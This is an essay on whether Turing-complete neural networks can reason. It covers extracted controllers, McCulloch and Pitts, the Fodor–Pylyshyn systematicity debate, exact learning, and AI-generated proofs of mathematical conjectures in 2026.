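The total error has to stay within this limit for runs of every length. After the extra training, the largest probability in every column of the universal controller was within 0.00000024 of 1. A threshold neuron removes small errors when it restores a bit, but the linear update doesn't guarantee that they disappear. If the activation lost that fraction at every step and never regained it, half would be gone after about three million steps, and copying 500 symbols takes fifteen million. The controllers' success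 in long tests suggests, but doesn't prove, that errors don't build up this way.

One can avoid the problem by writing the machine extracted from the trained network back into the matrices as exact 0s and 1s. The result is a network of the same kind, and the proof applies to it without any assumption about drift.

### What the expert and the grid contributed

Every trace came from an expert that Papazov and colleagues had designed by hand, so the training recovered a known interpreter rather than producing a new one. The grid also helps by performing the jumps between bookmarks and storing the symbol under each one. Someone must still write the program table for each new task.

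In the tests, software gave each controller the symbols from the expert's run, instead of letting it run freely, and compared each of its actions with the expert's. If every action matches and the arithmetic is the same, a free run should be identical, because the same actions lead to the same next symbols. But the tests of the linear controllers combined matrices in pairs, while a free run multiplies them in order, and the two methods can round differently. When Papazov and colleagues extracted the machines, they let the linear controllers run freely, but only on short inputs.

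The softmax version, which is the most direct way to get a discrete machine, failed on both decimal tasks. It could not fit even very small training sets because its probabilities quickly moved close to 0 or 1, where the gradients vanish. The proofs for decimal addition and multiplication therefore all concern machines obtained by grouping activations.

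## Does universality show that a network can reason?

The machine that Papazov and colleagues extracted from a small trained network can execute any program, but someone has to write the program. By the standards of computability theory, no machine is more powerful, yet few people would say that it reasons. Since 1943, people have nevertheless drawn conclusions about minds from results like this, some arguing that networks must be able to reason and others that they cannot.

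### From neurons to the laws of thought

McCulloch and Pitts thought that their networks offered a "psychological justification" of Turing's definition of computability, because organisms and Turing machines can compute the same numbers. According to Piccinini, this depends on assuming that networks with a tape can compute only what Turing machines can, that brains have the same limits as these networks, and that people doing calculations have the same limits as brains. If all three assumptions hold, a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can.

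The statement about networks with a tape is true, but the conclusion also depends on the statement about brains, which is an assumption. If we model neurons as units with arbitrary real numbers as weights, the same argument would imply that people can calculate things that no Turing machine can. Turing himself justified his definition without a theory of neurons, by considering what a person with pencil and paper does when following a fixed method.

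According to Piccinini, the 1943 paper changed what people meant by computing. Before it, computing was one human activity among others, like cooking or walking. Afterwards, people could regard everything a brain does as computing, and many readers took the Church–Turing thesis to be about the powers of brains. Piccinini finds it ironic that later writers cited the result as evidence that the brain computes, since McCulloch and Pitts had simplified neurons so that logic could describe them. The blog post *Did McCulloch and Pitts 1943 Offer a Theory of Cognition* mentions Ken Aizawa's doubts about how central digital computation was to the original theory. The 1943 paper mentions computation in only one passage.

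McCulloch and Pitts also concluded that the fundamental relations in psychology are those of two-valued logic. They took the smallest mental event to be the activity of a single neuron, which either fires or does not, just as a statement is either true or false.

This works only if a firing neuron asserts something. McCulloch and Pitts don't defend that idea, which they say McCulloch had reached years earlier through "considerations impertinent to this argument". Their theorems show that logic can describe the firing of neurons, but logic can also describe a staircase lamp that is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. The lamp computes XOR without asserting anything. Piccinini calls it dubious at best to infer from the logical description that neural pulses have content.

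Even if single neurons did make assertions, the mind as a whole could follow a different logic, just as a computer built entirely from two-valued gates can forecast a 70% chance of rain.

### "It is Turing complete, so it can reason"

A shorter, more recent argument is that reasoning is a kind of computation and a Turing-complete network can carry out any computation, so such a network can reason.

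Philosophers dispute whether reasoning is only computation. If it is, then some program reasons, and a network with suitable weights or a suitable starting memory would run it. This conclusion is about what could exist, and applying it to a network that someone has built requires several things that the theorems don't provide.

The weights must fit into a machine of feasible size. A table with a sensible reply to every question of 100 characters is finite, so some network can store it. But with an alphabet of 30 characters, the table has more than 10^147 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Training must also be able to find the weights, and Kearns and Valiant showed that this can be infeasible even for finite automata. The trained network must then work reliably on new problems, unlike the LSTM that matched *a*s and *b*s correctly up to 72 of each and failed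 at 73.

Turing completeness is also too common to be a sign of intelligence. A tag system is Turing complete, although it only deletes two letters and appends a word. Schuurmans and colleagues' loop remains Turing complete even when a table with 2,027 entries replaces the language model. Anyone who infers from Turing completeness that the language model can reason must conclude the same about the table. The table might reason if its string contained the right program, but then the achievement would lie in the program, which someone still has to find.

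If reasoning is computation, the universality theorems refute the objection that simple units connected by weights are the wrong kind of thing to carry it out.

### "It is finite, so it cannot reason"

The opposite argument is that no real network can reason. On this view, reasoning has no upper limit, since one can always add another step to a proof or another clause to a sentence, but every real network stores a finite number of bits and is therefore a finite automaton.

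Laptops are also finite automata, and brains have a finite number of noisy neurons. If the argument were sound, people could not reason either. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, leading advocates of neural networks in the 1980s, acknowledged that although threshold units can implement a Turing machine, real biological systems have finite hardware.

That remark appears in a footnote by two of their critics, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. Their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* gives a subtler version of the argument from finiteness, one that separates a machine's program from its memory. People understand difficult sentences better when they have more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that the limits come from memory and attention rather than from their knowledge of the language. Similarly, adding tape to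 a Turing machine expands its memory without changing its program. But adding units to a network changes its connections, and so produces a different machine. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that networks cannot have an expandable memory, and that if human thought is open-ended, the mind cannot be such a network.

Rumelhart and McClelland denied that this open-endedness is essential to human thought. They pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this kind of nesting is especially hard on memory. Other sentences with clauses inside clauses are easy to follow. In the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, for example, each new animal adds another clause.

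Fodor and Pylyshyn have the stronger argument about people, but their claim about networks is too general. Siegelmann and Sontag's network gains memory by using more digits, without new units or connections. Papazov and colleagues' controller writes on a grid, and a language model writes text that it can read back. In all three cases, the memory grows while the weights stay the same. A network can therefore keep its program separate from its memory if it has somewhere to write.

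A more useful question is whether a particular system can take enough steps and has enough memory to solve a particular problem. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method takes a million single-digit multiplications. Someone who keeps a running total has to store only about 4,000 digits at a time, including the two numbers. A language model that follows this method and writes one token per product needs a million tokens. If its context window holds 100,000, it can finish only by discarding old work.

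Questions like this have definite answers, which differ from system to system. A transformer probably cannot track five moving objects in a single pass, but it can if it writes out its steps. It is a finite automaton in both cases, so that classification does not explain the difference.

### The charge of mere implementation

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument does not depend on unlimited memory. They observe that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a property they call systematicity. Someone who learns a language from a phrase book could know only one of these sentences, but no native speaker is like that. They explain systematicity by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, consist of parts that can change places.

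Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. This rule works for any P and Q, however complicated, because P is literally part of the expression. The second machine is a network in which the node labelled "A and B" excites the node labelled "A". The labels are only for the reader. The "A and B" node does not contain the "A" node, and nothing about the connection between them makes the network infer C from "C and D".

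*Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are an inadequate theory of thought. If they explain it by implementing a system of sentence-like symbols, they are not an alternative to the symbolic theory. Universality makes the second case possible, since a network that can simulate a Turing machine can run any rules for manipulating symbols. But Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that the rules would then explain the thinking, and the network would explain only how the brain carries them out. They compare this to geology, where a molecular model of rock does not replace the theory of rivers and mountains.

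This charge does not show that networks cannot reason. A network that implements rules of inference draws inferences, just as a laptop that implements a chess program plays chess. Fodor and Pylyshyn deny that networks offer a new theory of the mind, but they do not deny that a network could have a mind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's critics also defended networks as a theory of cognition. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that many researchers had already built networks with structured representations, so structure could not be the main disagreement. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, found a flaw in the logic. Fodor and Pylyshyn show that a network with one node per concept cannot build complex thoughts out of simpler ones, and then say the same holds when each concept is a pattern over many nodes. If that were right,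 no network could build such thoughts, not even one that simulates a Turing machine, but both sides agree that such a network can. Chalmers compares exempting these networks to proving that life cannot arise on any planet and then making an exception for Earth.

One can read Fodor and Pylyshyn more charitably, as arguing that any system needs symbols with literal parts. Chalmers replies that this assumes what they have to prove, and offers an experiment as a counterexample. It used 125 sentences like "John loves Michael" and their 125 passive versions, with five possible words in each position. One network learned to compress each sentence into a code of 13 numbers, from which it could recover the words. Another learned from 75 pairs to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive version without first recovering the words. It was right on all 50 remaining sentences,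 and the reverse transformation worked equally well.

The experiment shows that a network can respond to the structure of a sentence without handling its words one by one. But the test was small. All the sentences had the same form, training covered 60% of them, and the compressing network had already processed every test sentence. The experiment establishes that suitable weights exist, and Chalmers does not present it as a model of how people learn.

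Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had anticipated such results. They argued that a theory must explain why minds are always systematic, whereas one can just as easily wire a network that is not. Chalmers answers that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. For him, the question is whether ordinary development leads to a systematic network from any reasonable starting point and in any reasonable environment, and he admits that nobody had an account of this in 1993. The disagreement had become one about learnability rather than expressivity. Trained networks can now supply evidence, but so far it is mixed, since networks with different architectures, position encodings or even random starts learn different rules.

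Chalmers also points out that even if networks merely implement the symbolic account of sentence-like thought, the mind does much else, including perceiving, moving and judging similarity. A behaviourist could have dismissed all of cognitive science with a similar argument, saying that it must either ignore conditioning or merely implement it.

### Does reasoning have to be exact?

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) focus on training rather than architecture. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, they argue that general intelligence requires sound deduction, and that this means answering every well-formed problem correctly. Ordinary training minimizes average error on problems like those in the training data. They conclude that researchers should aim instead for exact learning, which minimizes error on the worst possible input.

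Their simplest example shows how much the two goals can differ. It uses two rules for comparing a pair of 50-bit numbers. One outputs 1 if the left number is at least as large as the right, and the other outputs 1 only if the left is strictly larger. A single threshold neuron can compute either rule. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 10^15 random pairs. By a theorem in the paper, any learner that sees fewer than about 560 trillion random examples has at least a 25% chance of failing to identify one of the rules.

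The mistake would hardly ever matter on random pairs. But a program that checks whether a customer's balance covers a price would make the mistake whenever the two amounts were equal.

Ordinary feedforward networks trained by gradient descent have this difficulty with both rules. Exchanging the two numbers and swapping the outputs 0 and 1 turns one rule into the other. Training from random weights normally doesn't favour either output or either input position, so it favours neither rule until the training data include two equal numbers.

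Well-chosen examples help a lot. György and colleagues prove that for any rule a single threshold neuron can compute on 100 bits, some set of at most 202 examples is enough to teach the rule to a learner that puts the boundary between the two outputs as far as possible from the examples. The right set depends on both the rule and the learner, so whoever chooses the examples must already know the rule.

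György and colleagues also trained a transformer on small logic puzzles, such as deciding whether someone is grumpy, given that they are frail and that frail people are grumpy. In earlier experiments, networks trained on puzzles from one random generator did badly on puzzles from another, even though both generators cover the same puzzles. When the training data included every step of the deduction, their transformer scored 100% on puzzles from the generator used in training and 99.9% on those from the other, which is a large improvement but still not exact learning.

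György and colleagues want learning methods that make networks exact. Unlike Fodor and Pylyshyn, they do not claim that minds are exact or that networks cannot be. One objection they discuss is that current methods may remove the remaining mistakes without changing the goal. They accept that this could happen, but answer that even rare mistakes are unacceptable where they could cause a catastrophe. Another objection is that nobody could verify success, because testing a network's comparisons on every pair of 50-bit numbers takes 2^100 trials. They hope for methods that verify a network by examining its internals. Papazov and colleagues' proofs do this, but only for machines with a few dozen states.

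A stronger objection is that people make slips when adding long columns of figures and can still reason. General intelligence, at least as humans have it, therefore does not require exactness. György and colleagues' argument supports the weaker conclusion that a machine must be nearly exact if people are to rely on its deductions without checking them.

The learner can be allowed many mistakes if something else checks its output. In systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a network proposes steps of a proof and a formal program accepts only valid ones. György and colleagues agree that the network's errors then only slow the system down, but they caution that the problem must first be stated in a formal language. In one system they cite, automatic translation was correct 76% of the time on familiar kinds of problem and 46% on unfamiliar ones. For a single important theorem, however,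 experts can check the translation of the statement by hand.

### Two proofs from 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (October 2026) described the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and published the proof with a version in the proof-checking language Lean.

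In early November, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speedups. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026). Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have understood it.

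These proofs are more direct evidence about reasoning than any universality theorem. The systems could not have memorized them, because nobody had proved either conjecture before. If reasoning means reaching new conclusions through valid steps, these systems can reason. Neither the proofs nor a theorem about Turing machines would be enough for someone who thinks that reasoning also requires consciousness.

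A short program can list all possible texts in order of length and use Lean to check whether each one proves a given conjecture. Siegelmann and Sontag's universal network could run this program, and with unlimited time and memory it would eventually find both proofs. Networks have therefore been able to prove these conjectures in principle since 1991. But this search is infeasible in practice, because an alphabet of 50 characters gives about 10^1,699 texts of just 1,000 characters. Trained systems found both proofs in a feasible time, which no universality theorem predicted.

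The finiteness of real networks did not rule out the proofs either, because each proof has a fixed length and the system needed only enough steps and memory to find it. The system also did not have to be exact, since it could make any number of false starts before finding a proof that Lean accepts. Two successes on famous problems do not show how often the same systems make mistakes on ordinary ones, where usually nobody runs a proof checker.
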